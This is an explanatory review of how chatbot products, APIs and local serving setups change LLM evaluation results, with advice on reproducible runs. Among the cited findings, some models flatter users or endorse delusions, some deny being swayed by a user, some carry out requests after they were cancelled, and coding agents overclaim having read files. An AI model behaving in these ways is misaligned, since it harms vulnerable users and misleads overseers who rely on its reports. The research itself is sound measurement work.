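In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to seven chat systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) and to the closest matching API model for each. They ran the tests between March and May 2026, using nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and the other three cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy. Because a chat window takes one question at a time, they used a published subset of 858 of the 28,659 questions in the six general benchmarks and sampled the other three.

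Wang and colleagues used browser software to type each prompt into the chat box. The software waited until every chat and API session had its model selected and its prompt ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to fall between the chat and API runs being compared. The researchers turned off memory, chat history and tools. They could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the chat and the API, with a request not to use it. They ran each question five times per route and used the same scoring software for all the answers.

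On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Answers through the API were also more consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9 per cent through the API and 94.8 per cent in the chat products.

| System | API accuracy | API lead in accuracy (points) | Agreement, API | Agreement, chat product |
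|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 88.9% | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 90.4% | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 85.7% | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 90.6% | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Most of the difference in consistency comes from ChatGPT. For the five Claude and Gemini systems it averages only about one point.

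The accuracy gap also varies between benchmarks, and the sycophancy test accounts for much of it. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each post is paired with a version told from the opposite perspective, in which the poster is in the wrong. A model fails the pair if it takes the poster's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27 per cent of pairs through the API and 56 per cent in the chat product. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points.

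Another large gap appeared on WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fills a blank in a sentence. GPT 5.4 Thinking got 94 per cent right through the API and 75 per cent in ChatGPT, where it also often gave different answers to the same question. But GPT 5.3 Instant did better in ChatGPT than through the API on three benchmarks. On one of these, the test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking led GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8 to 91.5 per cent through the API but trailed it by 90.8 to 93.9 per cent in ChatGPT. A researcher therefore cannot predict a model's score in ChatGPT by subtracting 3.4 points from its API score.

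### Trying to make the API behave like the product

If the hidden system prompt caused the gap, adding that prompt to API requests should close the gap. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using system prompts that other people had extracted or published. Agreement fell from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent, close to the chat products' 94.8 per cent. The accuracy gap barely changed. They report that its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. A plain average of the differences they list gives smaller figures, about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but the gap still does not narrow.

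The individual results show how poorly the added prompts reproduced the products:

| System and benchmark | API alone | API with circulated prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

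The prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its score in ChatGPT, but it pushed Gemini well past its chatbot score and moved Claude Opus in the wrong direction. On HellaSwag, a score that had been close to ChatGPT's fell by 25 points when the prompt was added. System prompts can therefore change scores by more than the gap between the API and the chatbot. The circulated texts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real system prompts could still be causing the gap even though these texts did not close it.

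Wang and colleagues also varied the decoding settings, using temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and two limits on how many of the less likely tokens the software could draw from. None of these settings changed accuracy significantly. Only one of eight tests that varied the amount of reasoning showed a significant effect, a range of 2.2 points for GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag. They ran these tests on just four models and two benchmarks, HellaSwag and the bias test, where the average gap was 2.4 points. They did not run them on WinoGrande or the sycophancy test, where the gaps were much larger.

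Having less time to think is unlikely to fully explain the model's poor WinoGrande score in ChatGPT. When Wang and colleagues compared model versions through the API, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4 per cent even with its reasoning switched off, ten points more than GPT 5.4 Thinking scored in ChatGPT.

### Why the weights may differ too

Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the API and the chat products used the same weights. Providers do not generally reveal which version of a model produced a given chat reply, so the researchers had to identify the nearest API model from documentation, the names shown on screen and release announcements. They matched GPT 5.4 Thinking with a snapshot dated 5 March 2026, but for GPT 5.3 Instant they had only an alias, `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. For both Gemini systems they used one preview model, set to low thinking for "Fast" and high for "Thinking". The chat product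 could have been running a newer version or a more heavily quantised copy in any of these cases.

They compared accounts in case a provider was sending some users to another model. The three accounts for each provider got similar scores on the bias test. The largest difference was in ChatGPT, where one account scored 90.7 per cent and the other two about 94, which could be chance. But this check cannot detect a difference that affects every chat user and no API customer.

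The paper also contains conflicting descriptions of one of its controls. According to its description of the method, every question went into a new chat, but according to an appendix, the 200 bias questions ran one after another in a single session, so later ones came with a conversation history. Wang and colleagues repeated that benchmark with separate chats for Claude Haiku and GPT 5.3 Instant, and the scores moved by less than a point, so the order of questions probably did not matter there. They did not run this check on the benchmarks with the largest gaps.

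The 3.4-point gap therefore combines the effects of everything that differed between the routes, possibly including the weights. It is good evidence that an API score can mislead someone who wants to know how the chat product performs, but it does not show how either route compares with the bare model.

### Long conversations with a troubled user

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of a chatbot. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) instead compared conversations with a user who seemed to be losing touch with reality. They wrote the user's opening, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote the rest of the user's lines, playing a trusting person who could be led into delusional thinking. Research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

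The study used 14 opening messages from an existing test, SpiralBench. Five suggest mania or psychosis, five concern conspiracy theories, and the other four are more open-ended. In one, the user has slept two hours, believes the lifts in their building stop at whichever floor they think of, and wants a plan for the day. Each message began a 20-turn conversation in each of four set-ups (GPT-4o and GPT-5, each in ChatGPT and through the API), for a total of 56 conversations.

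The API models should have closely matched the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI says `gpt-5-chat-latest` points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, and Kirgis and colleagues understood that both endpoints existed to let researchers evaluate the chat models. They accessed the endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. In ChatGPT, they used temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next.

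Two research assistants marked each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours. They gave every instance a strength from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several. The scores below are the average total strength per turn:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
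| Treating delusions as true | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's strength score for referring users to outside help was 0.81 in ChatGPT and 0.02 through the API, a ratio of about 40. That ratio is imprecise because strength scores are not simple counts, and because the API score is so small that rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 32 to 54, but the difference is still very large. Someone who had tested only the API would have concluded that GPT-4o almost never suggests that a person in this state seek help.

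GPT-5 showed the opposite difference, making more referrals through the API than in ChatGPT. Through the API, GPT-4o was at first much quicker to endorse delusions and escalate than in ChatGPT, but after about 15 turns it was equally bad in both. A shorter test would therefore have found a larger difference.

The two assistants agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 across all eight behaviours, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.52 for the totals of harmful and helpful behaviour. It was lower for harmful advice, at 0.09, and highest for referrals to help, at 0.68. The most striking result concerns referrals. GPT-5 also graded the conversations, and the main comparisons came out the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

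The small sample is a greater weakness. Each opening produced only one conversation per set-up, so every figure in the table comes from 14 conversations. Kimi K2 also responded to what the chatbot said, so a chance difference in an early reply could have changed the rest of the conversation. Kirgis and colleagues had not checked their simulated user against real conversations, and their conversations lasted 20 turns, far fewer than many of the real ones that have ended badly. They tested two models from one company, without memory.

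The paper lists several possible differences between ChatGPT and the API, including fine-tuning, system prompts, quantisation and safety filters. Routing is another, because ChatGPT had begun to pass some sensitive messages to other models and nothing indicated that the API did the same. If ChatGPT did this during the tests, another model wrote some of the referrals credited to GPT-4o.

### An endpoint that reversed its behaviour

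Kirgis and colleagues also compared API results from two periods. SpiralBench's creator, Samuel Paech, had tested both endpoints in mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, and Kirgis and colleagues ran their own API tests in early October. They compared only the 14 openings common to both sets of tests, using GPT-5's grades for both.

In August, `gpt-5-chat-latest` showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Researchers who tested it only in August would have warned people about GPT-5, while those who tested it only in October might have recommended it, though both groups would have reported testing the same endpoint.

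A change in how the researchers ran or graded the test could produce such a reversal. That is less likely, because a different procedure should have affected both models, and GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had pointed the alias at new weights. On 3 October it announced that it had retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to distress, and the endpoint was supposed to follow the version in ChatGPT. The dates are consistent with this, although the tests may have begun before the new version reached the API.

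Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a dated snapshot, if the provider offers one. But a snapshot fixes only the version of the model that the provider says it is serving, and the provider can still add text to the prompt.

### Hidden text in the API

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, found signs of such text in October 2026 while studying whether models give in more readily to a user who corrects a real mistake than to one who pushes a false answer. Their seven models included GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, chosen as versions with less and more reasoning. They accessed both through OpenRouter, with requests sent only to OpenAI's own servers.

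An API can report how many tokens the prompt contained, and that number includes text the caller cannot see. Basta and colleagues sent identical messages to the two models and compared the counts. They give only the result, a fixed difference of about 1,425 tokens, but invented numbers show how the subtraction works:

| Message | Count for Luna | Count for Luna Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
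| Short question | 30 | 1,455 | 1,425 |
| Long question | 430 | 1,855 | 1,425 |

Let *u* be the number of tokens in the user's message and its ordinary formatting, and let *h* be the number in any hidden text. Each count is then *u* + *h*. If both models use the same tokenizer, *u* is the same for both and disappears in the subtraction:

(*u* + *h*ₚᵣₒ) − (*u* + *h*ₗᵤₙₐ) = *h*ₚᵣₒ − *h*ₗᵤₙₐ ≈ 1,425

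Using messages of different lengths helps to rule out the tokenizer as the explanation. If Luna Pro's tokenizer cut text into smaller pieces, the difference would grow with message length. A constant difference suggests that the server adds a block of text to every message.

The subtraction gives only how much more hidden text Luna Pro has than Luna, because anything OpenAI adds to both models cancels out. If Luna had 200 hidden tokens, for example, Luna Pro would have about 1,625. The method also doesn't show what the text contains. At a typical rate for English, 1,425 tokens is about a thousand words, which is enough for detailed instructions, but the text could also be something else, such as descriptions of tools.

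Basta and colleagues concluded that comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of reasoning. For example, after giving in to a user who was wrong, the models had to say whether the user's message had changed their answer. Luna denied it in 8 of 119 cases, and Luna Pro in 2 of 103. Extra reasoning might make a model more candid, but so might a line in the hidden text. With so few denials, the difference could also be chance.

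They also found that the same conversation could get different replies on different runs, even at temperature 0. An API caller can request a decoding setting but does not control the rest of the serving software.

### When a study credits "the models themselves"

Some researchers use an API specifically to avoid the product layers. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advise people in distress. In the tests, run between June and August 2026, GPT-4.1 also played seven family carers, each of whom had learned that day that a close relative had dementia. Each model advised all seven, giving 28 conversations of up to ten turns per speaker.

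All four models wrote more than the carers, from 1.8 times as many words for DeepSeek to 3.3 times for Mistral. Their replies averaged between 276 and 587 words, which is a lot to take in for someone who has just had bad news. They also tended to offer solutions before exploring the carer's situation.

Fonseca and colleagues used the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, with its content filters at the lowest setting and what they call the provider's default minimal system prompt. They therefore attribute the behaviour they observed to "the models themselves" rather than to product moderation. They add that commercial assistants built on the same models may behave differently.

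The paper gives good grounds for ruling out the consumer apps. Its conversations did not pass through ChatGPT's memory or the Claude app's system prompt, and it gives the version of each model. A content filter is also an unlikely cause of long replies, especially in models from four different developers. The finding about length relies on word counts, which require no judgement, while the finding about premature solutions came from a single AI grader.

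But even with the apps ruled out, Azure's own settings and serving software, and any text the service adds, could still have affected the replies. So could the study's minimal system prompt, since length is one of the easiest things for a prompt to change. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code, described earlier, were a single instruction. The ratio of words also depends on how much the carer says, so the same advisers would have looked like better listeners with a more talkative carer. The study supports only the claim that these four models gave long replies to these simulated carers on Azure, with that prompt and at a temperature of 0.

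Other researchers can test the broader claim for DeepSeek-V3.2 because its weights are public. They could run the model on their own machine with the same seven carers and a prompt they had written out in full. If its replies still averaged nearly 300 words, Azure could not be the reason for their length. They could then add an instruction to be brief and see how much shorter the replies become.

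## Fixing a model's version and running it offline

Running DeepSeek-V3.2 locally with the seven simulated carers would remove Azure as a possible cause of the long replies, but the software that runs open-weight models has its own defaults for the version of the weights, their precision, the system prompt, the temperature and the length of conversation that the model can read. Two people who report running "DeepSeek-V3.2 locally" may therefore have tested different setups. To prevent this, a researcher fixes each of these settings and keeps a record that someone else can check.

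### The files

Most developers publish their weights in a repository on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The repository keeps a history of its saved states, called commits, each with its own identifier. If the user doesn't name a commit, the usual download tools take the newest state of the main branch, which the owner can change at any time. Developers sometimes correct a template or a settings file after release without changing the weights. A researcher who names the same commit for two runs can rule out edits to the repository as the reason their results differ.

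Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, identifies models by tags, which can move in the same way. In early 2025 the tag `deepseek-r1:8b` fetched a small model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's output. The tag later moved to a newer model built on Alibaba's Qwen3. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026), a study of how models behave after a user talks them into a false answer, used the tag after it had moved and warns readers not to confuse the Qwen3 model with the Llama one. Both are far smaller than the 671-billion-parameter R1 in DeepSeek's own app, so someone who types "deepseek-r1" into Ollama may not get the model they have read about.

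The next step is to store a copy of every file and record its digest, or hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If a single byte changes, so does the digest. With the stored copy, the researcher can still run the model if the repository disappears, and can detect a damaged or substituted file by computing its digest again and comparing it with the recorded one. Dutta and colleagues printed the full digests of all eight of their local models, so a reader can check whether a tag still fetches the same model.

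### The text that the model receives

The tokenizer and the chat template usually come with the weights, but in separate files, and the researcher has to fix them too. The template deserves a close look because it may add text that nobody asked for. Meta's template for Llama 3.2 produces the following sequence when a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and writes no system prompt:

| Order | What goes into the sequence | Where it comes from |
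|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker for the start of the text and a header with the role "system" | Template |
| 2 | "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" | Template |
| 3 | "Today Date:" and a date | The computer's clock, or 26 July 2024 if the software cannot supply a date |
| 4 | The system prompt | Researcher; empty here |
| 5 | An end marker, a header with the role "user", the question and another end marker | Template and user |
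| 6 | A header with the role "assistant", after which the model writes | Template |

As with gpt-oss, an empty system prompt still leaves a system message with a date in it. The date comes from the computer's clock, so it changes even when the computer is offline, but the template accepts a fixed date instead.

If the user provides no system message, the chat template for Qwen2.5, an older model from Alibaba, inserts one that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. A researcher who asked the model about its identity would partly be measuring the effect of that message.

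Options that are supposed to change the template also need checking. Dutta and colleagues wanted DeepSeek's models to answer without reasoning first. Ollama has a setting for this, but the models failed the researchers' preliminary checks with that setting alone. The researchers had to write out the whole input themselves, including an empty reasoning passage that was already closed.

### Precision and serving software

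A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and roughly 16 gigabytes at between four and five bits, so programs for personal computers usually download a quantised version, in which the weights are rounded to fewer bits. The precision is not always clear from the model's name. Dutta and colleagues' `deepseek-r1:7b` was in the same 4-bit format as their `qwen3.5:4b-q4_K_M`, but only the second tag includes the format. Recording the precision keeps readers from mistaking an effect of rounding for a property of the original weights.

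Differences in how models are run matter especially when a study compares two models. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what an assistant does when someone cancels a request it has promised to carry out, such as booking a room. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the cancelled request in 69 per cent of runs and the larger Qwen3.8-27B in none. Wei and colleagues treat this mainly as an effect of size, but they acknowledge that the two models also ran at different precisions and on different servers. The models also belong to different generations of Qwen. The difference in precision probably explains little of a 69-point gap, but it could explain much of a five-point one.

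The version of the serving software needs to be fixed along with the weights, because an update can change how it does the arithmetic or applies the template. Researchers can run the software from a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. An image's digest always identifies the same image, whereas its version tag can be reassigned to a different one. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) repeated a simulation of 50 AI agents ten times. Before the first run, they used digests to fix the weights of their main model, Qwen3.5-122B, and the image of vLLM, a widely used serving program.

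Alisch and colleagues ruled out commercial APIs because the ten runs took days, and an unannounced update in that time could have caused differences between runs. With the weights and software fixed, they could attribute the differences to random draws and to how those draws affected when the agents acted. A container does not include the graphics card or its driver, so the researcher has to record those separately.

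### Settings, network and log

The default decoding settings often come from a file in the model's repository, so a researcher who doesn't change them may run one model at a temperature of 0.6 and another at 1.0. Alisch and colleagues kept the settings that came with their model, including a temperature of 0.6, and checked that the program passing requests to their servers added none of its own. They did not fix a seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws, because they wanted to measure the variation between runs.

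A program can also change the seed a researcher sets. Dutta and colleagues chose 1729, but their program combined it with the model, the question and the stage of the test to make a new seed for each request. Requests they meant to compare therefore had different seeds, a problem they corrected in a later run. The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, but the mismatch added another possible cause of differences to rule out.

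Another setting that is easy to miss is the context length, the amount of text the model can process at once. Ollama's default on ordinary machines was once 2,048 tokens and later 4,096, although many models can handle far more. When a conversation exceeds the limit, Ollama can drop the oldest messages without reporting an error. A 20-turn conversation like those Kirgis and colleagues held with ChatGPT could easily reach 8,000 tokens, and under either default the model would no longer receive the opening messages. Dutta and colleagues explicitly set the limit to 8,192 tokens.

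The researcher then disconnects the machine or starts the container without network access. This rules out web search and automatic updates. It also exposes a common problem, where the software downloads the newest version of a missing file without warning. If the model still answers offline, everything it needs is on the disk.

The last step is to save the exact tokens the model receives after the software applies the template. Saving only the user's message would miss an inserted date or a shortened history. Converting the saved tokens back into text takes seconds and reveals most of these mistakes. It can also reveal a duplicated start marker, which appears when one program adds the marker as part of the template and another adds it again.

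Dutta and colleagues' experience shows the value of a complete log. They required their models to reply in four fields: the answer, a confidence value, whether the model abstained, and its stance. When they repeated part of the study, their program accidentally put the fields in alphabetical order. "Abstain" then came before "answer", so the models presumably had to declare whether they were abstaining before writing an answer. The researchers excluded that run, restored the order and started again.

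Researchers fixed the weights of Llama 3.2 3B for a corrected run of their experiment, but they still could not reproduce their original results. In 46 conversations, the model had accepted a false answer from the user. When the researchers asked the question again, it gave the right answer 7 times in the original run and 16 times in the corrected one. They had not kept the original requests exactly as sent, so they could not establish what else had changed. A reader who saw only the two scores might have concluded that someone had improved the model.

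### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

At temperature 0, the software skips the random draw and always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The same weights and input should then always give the same reply, but on a busy server they often do not.

The reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use, stores numbers at roughly this precision, although graphics cards usually keep more digits while they add.

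A model's token scores depend on very many such sums. A graphics card splits long sums into parts, and the fastest way to split them depends on the card and the batch size. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many people are using it at that moment. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The new token then becomes part of the model's input, and the rest of the reply may differ as well.

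Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, in 992 replies and as New York City in the other eight.

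Horace He and colleagues argued that a graphics card normally repeats a calculation exactly if it gets the same batch. Many engineers had blamed differing replies on cards finishing parallel additions in an unpredictable order, but by this argument that is rarely the cause. The team rewrote parts of the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the software slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

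In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the number and type of graphics cards. They used greedy decoding in bfloat16 with a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Its accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent, and the length of its replies by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models are especially affected because they write so much before answering, so a small numerical difference has many chances to change a token. Calculating at 32 bits greatly reduced the variation. To avoid doubling the memory needed for the weights, Yuan and colleagues proposed storing them at 16 bits and converting them to 32 only for the calculation.

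Since the autumn of 2025, vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, have offered modes that prevent other people's requests from affecting a reply. He and colleagues had to write their own code for this, but a researcher in 2026 could switch on one of these modes. SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about a third with its mode. These modes address differences in batch size but do not guarantee the same reply on a different graphics card or after a software update.

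Users of hosted products have less control. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI through the companies' own command-line programs. None of these programs let them set a seed, so they ran each test 20 times and reported the spread of results.

Someone who sends one request at a time to their own machine avoids the batch problem. In their corrected run, Dutta and colleagues loaded only one model at a time, sent each of 276 requests three times, and got three identical replies to each. Ordinary variation between requests therefore did not cause the mismatch with their earlier results.

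### What lower precision changes

Four bits can represent only 16 values. To quantise a model to four bits, software typically divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. This slightly alters most of the weights, which changes the token probabilities. The effect on behaviour may be too small to notice or large enough to reverse a result, and researchers can find out only by testing the behaviour they care about.

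Dutta and colleagues did this for one of their main findings. They took 167 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 3.5 4B had accepted a false answer, and wrote two versions of each. One version kept the false claims as firm statements, while the other presented them as unverified quotations. They then asked the question again and compared how often each model repeated the false answer after the two versions. They had originally run this test with 4-bit weights and now repeated it at 16 bits:

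| Model | Extra false answers after firm statements, 4-bit | The same, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.1 points | 59.1 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4.1 points | 8.1 points |

For Llama, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 10.8. The finding that firm statements strongly affect this model clearly still holds, but the test could not have detected a change of a few points.

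Dutta and colleagues do not conclude that quantisation makes no difference. When they raised the precision, they also switched from Ollama to MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and the two changes could have had opposite effects. They had also chosen the conversations because the 4-bit models had given in to the user. The rerun therefore tests what happens after a model has accepted a false answer. It does not show whether the 16-bit models would have accepted it as often.

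A researcher whose computer cannot hold the 16-bit weights can run the full test at 4 bits and repeat a sample of it at 16 bits on a rented machine. It is best to draw the sample from all the cases, including those where the 4-bit model behaved well, and to use the same software for both runs.

### How much repeated runs vary

Identical replies help researchers trace a fault, but many questions about a model concern how often it does something. To answer those, researchers need to know how much their results vary between runs and whether they would get similar results on a different machine.

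*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) used local 4-bit models to rate how emotionally aroused speakers seemed in videos of Canadian parliamentary debates. Licht recorded the exact revision of each model and used greedy decoding. In February 2026, Licht reran the same tests with a new graphics card and several software updates. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.996 for one model and at 0.970 and 0.960 for two others, with no overall shift up or down.

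The two models with lower correlations are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Licht had expected these to be more sensitive to the change, because the choice of parts can also vary. The scoring method probably helped keep all the correlations high. Licht averaged the numbers on the rating scale, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a small change in probability made only a small change in the score. Such a change can have a larger effect on a long written reply, as the replies about Feynman show.

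Hosted models can be fairly consistent too. When Licht repeated a sample of ratings with Google's Gemini, the average standard deviation was less than 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 9, or less than 2.5 per cent of the scale's range. The local models' old and new scores typically differed by a similar amount, from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether coding agents had admitted to leaving files unread. They submitted each of 774 cases eight times, and Claude gave the same verdict every time in 91 per cent of cases. Neither check rules out a later change by the provider.

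*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) reports that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) compared language models with crowd workers who labelled texts in repeated rounds over several months. The models' results generally varied more from round to round than the workers' did, but those of a locally installed version of Llama varied less.

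Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this comparison uses several models but only one pool of workers. People might look less consistent with several separate pools, or with newly hired research assistants each month. The objection matters less for the Llama result, which compares one model with one pool. More varied human coders would also only make Llama look steadier, so the local model's advantage would probably remain.

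Since exact repetition is often impossible, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose comparing distributions of results. A researcher runs the task several times and reports the mean and the spread. A replication succeeds if its result falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations. In three runs they report, Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, labelled political advertisements with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The F1 score combines how many of the model's labels were right with how many of the true cases it found. Two standard deviations on either side of the mean gives a range from about 0.511 to 0.515, although three runs are too few to estimate the spread well.

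A narrow range like this doesn't show that the model is accurate, and an F1 score of 0.51 is mediocre. Individual answers can also change without widening the range, because two runs can make the same number of mistakes on different texts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend also reporting how many individual labels change.

Alisch and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a simulated society. Their 50 agents had written personalities and memories, and could choose whom to contact. Over ten runs, 32 of 37 measures of the agents' behaviour met the researchers' standard for stability. The agents' tendency to prefer partners from their own region was one of the five that did not. A researcher who ran the simulation only once could have reported a regional preference that might not appear in a second run.

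With Qwen, some pairs of agents became regular partners in several runs, more often than chance would predict. This pattern disappeared when Alisch and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with Llama 4 Scout. Only 11 pairs formed in three or more runs, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Outsiders cannot rerun the experiment because the company behind the study has not released the software that runs the simulated world.

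### When the model is too large

Alisch and colleagues' main model has 122 billion weights, which take up 244 gigabytes at 16 bits each. They split each copy across four NVIDIA H100 chips and used 32 chips in total, far more than most researchers have. Researchers with less hardware can pay a company that hosts open-weight models and fix as much of the setup as that company allows.

Smyth and colleagues took this route for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which they reached through OpenRouter. OpenRouter can send successive requests to different hosting companies, so they turned off this switching and tied each run to one company. They used two companies for each model, with 50 runs at each. In every run the agent had to review a set of files, some of which contained planted defects:

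| Model | Hosting company | Runs in which the agent read from every file | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Baidu | 14 of 50 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Novita | 19 of 50 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 19 of 50 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Novita | 24 of 50 | 38% |

The runs at each company contained 150 defects in total, so chance alone is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's 19-point difference, but the possibility is not negligible because an agent that skips many files will miss several defects at once. The companies may also have used different precision, templates or serving software, or altered the weights. Smyth and colleagues describe their combined figures as results for a mixture of hosts, not as a clean measure of either model.

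The choice of host also affects how the two models compare. At Novita, which hosted both, DeepSeek missed 42 per cent of the defects and Qwen missed 38 per cent, a gap of 4 points. Someone who tested DeepSeek at Baidu and Qwen at Novita would have found a gap of 23 points and might have attributed all of it to the models.

Hosting companies also withdraw models. Dutta and colleagues tested Qwen 3.6 through the hosting company Groq, which later replaced it with Qwen 3.8. They kept the endpoint names and records of their requests, but Groq had not given them a fixed identifier for the weights, tokenizer or template. Anyone who repeats the test on a downloaded copy of Qwen 3.6 therefore cannot confirm that the copy is the same as the one Groq ran.

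## Which comparisons show where a behaviour comes from

Suppose a hosted chatbot has started to flatter its users, and a researcher wants to find out why using a local model that is held constant. The local run can't tell the researcher anything about the chatbot unless it is compared with something else.

Four comparisons are useful, and each supports a different conclusion. A researcher can run the same weights that the product uses, add imitation product layers to a local model one at a time, test a frozen local model alongside the chatbot on every test date, or study another model in place of one whose weights are secret.

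### Running the product's own weights

The most direct comparison is possible when a provider has published the weights behind its chatbot, as DeepSeek has. The researcher sends the same prompts to the chatbot and to a local copy of the model with no memory or system prompt, then grades both sets of replies the same way. If both flatter the user, the weights can produce flattery without the provider's additions. If only the chatbot does, the cause is something that differs between the two, such as the system prompt, the memory, a decoding setting or the serving software.

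Equal scores do not prove that the layers have no effect. A system prompt that discourages flattery and a memory feature that encourages it could cancel each other out, so the product and the local copy would both flatter in 30 per cent of replies. The comparison also assumes that the product runs the published weights, and checking this takes separate statistical tests. Companies disclose little that would help. Of the seven hosting companies that *Silent Updates* (2026) examined, only Together AI stated the numerical precision of its deployments.

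Researchers can apply the same logic to part of a closed system. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) measured how often AI agents declined to respond when a user challenged them in a public forum. In a forum about building computers, Anthropic's command-line agent declined 32 per cent of challenges when it used the default alias "opus". With Opus 4.7 named explicitly, the rate was between 7 and 11 per cent, both in the same agent and through a direct API call. Removing the agent software made little difference, so the alias is the more likely cause of the higher rate. However, the study had far fewer records for the alias, which weakens the evidence.

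### Adding the layers one at a time

If the product and the local copy behave differently, the researcher can try to rebuild the product in steps. The first run uses the local model alone. Later runs add a system prompt, then stored notes about an invented user, then a long conversation history. The questions and the grading stay the same throughout. Michaelov and colleagues point out that with open versions of every component, researchers could work out what each one contributes, as well as what the model does.

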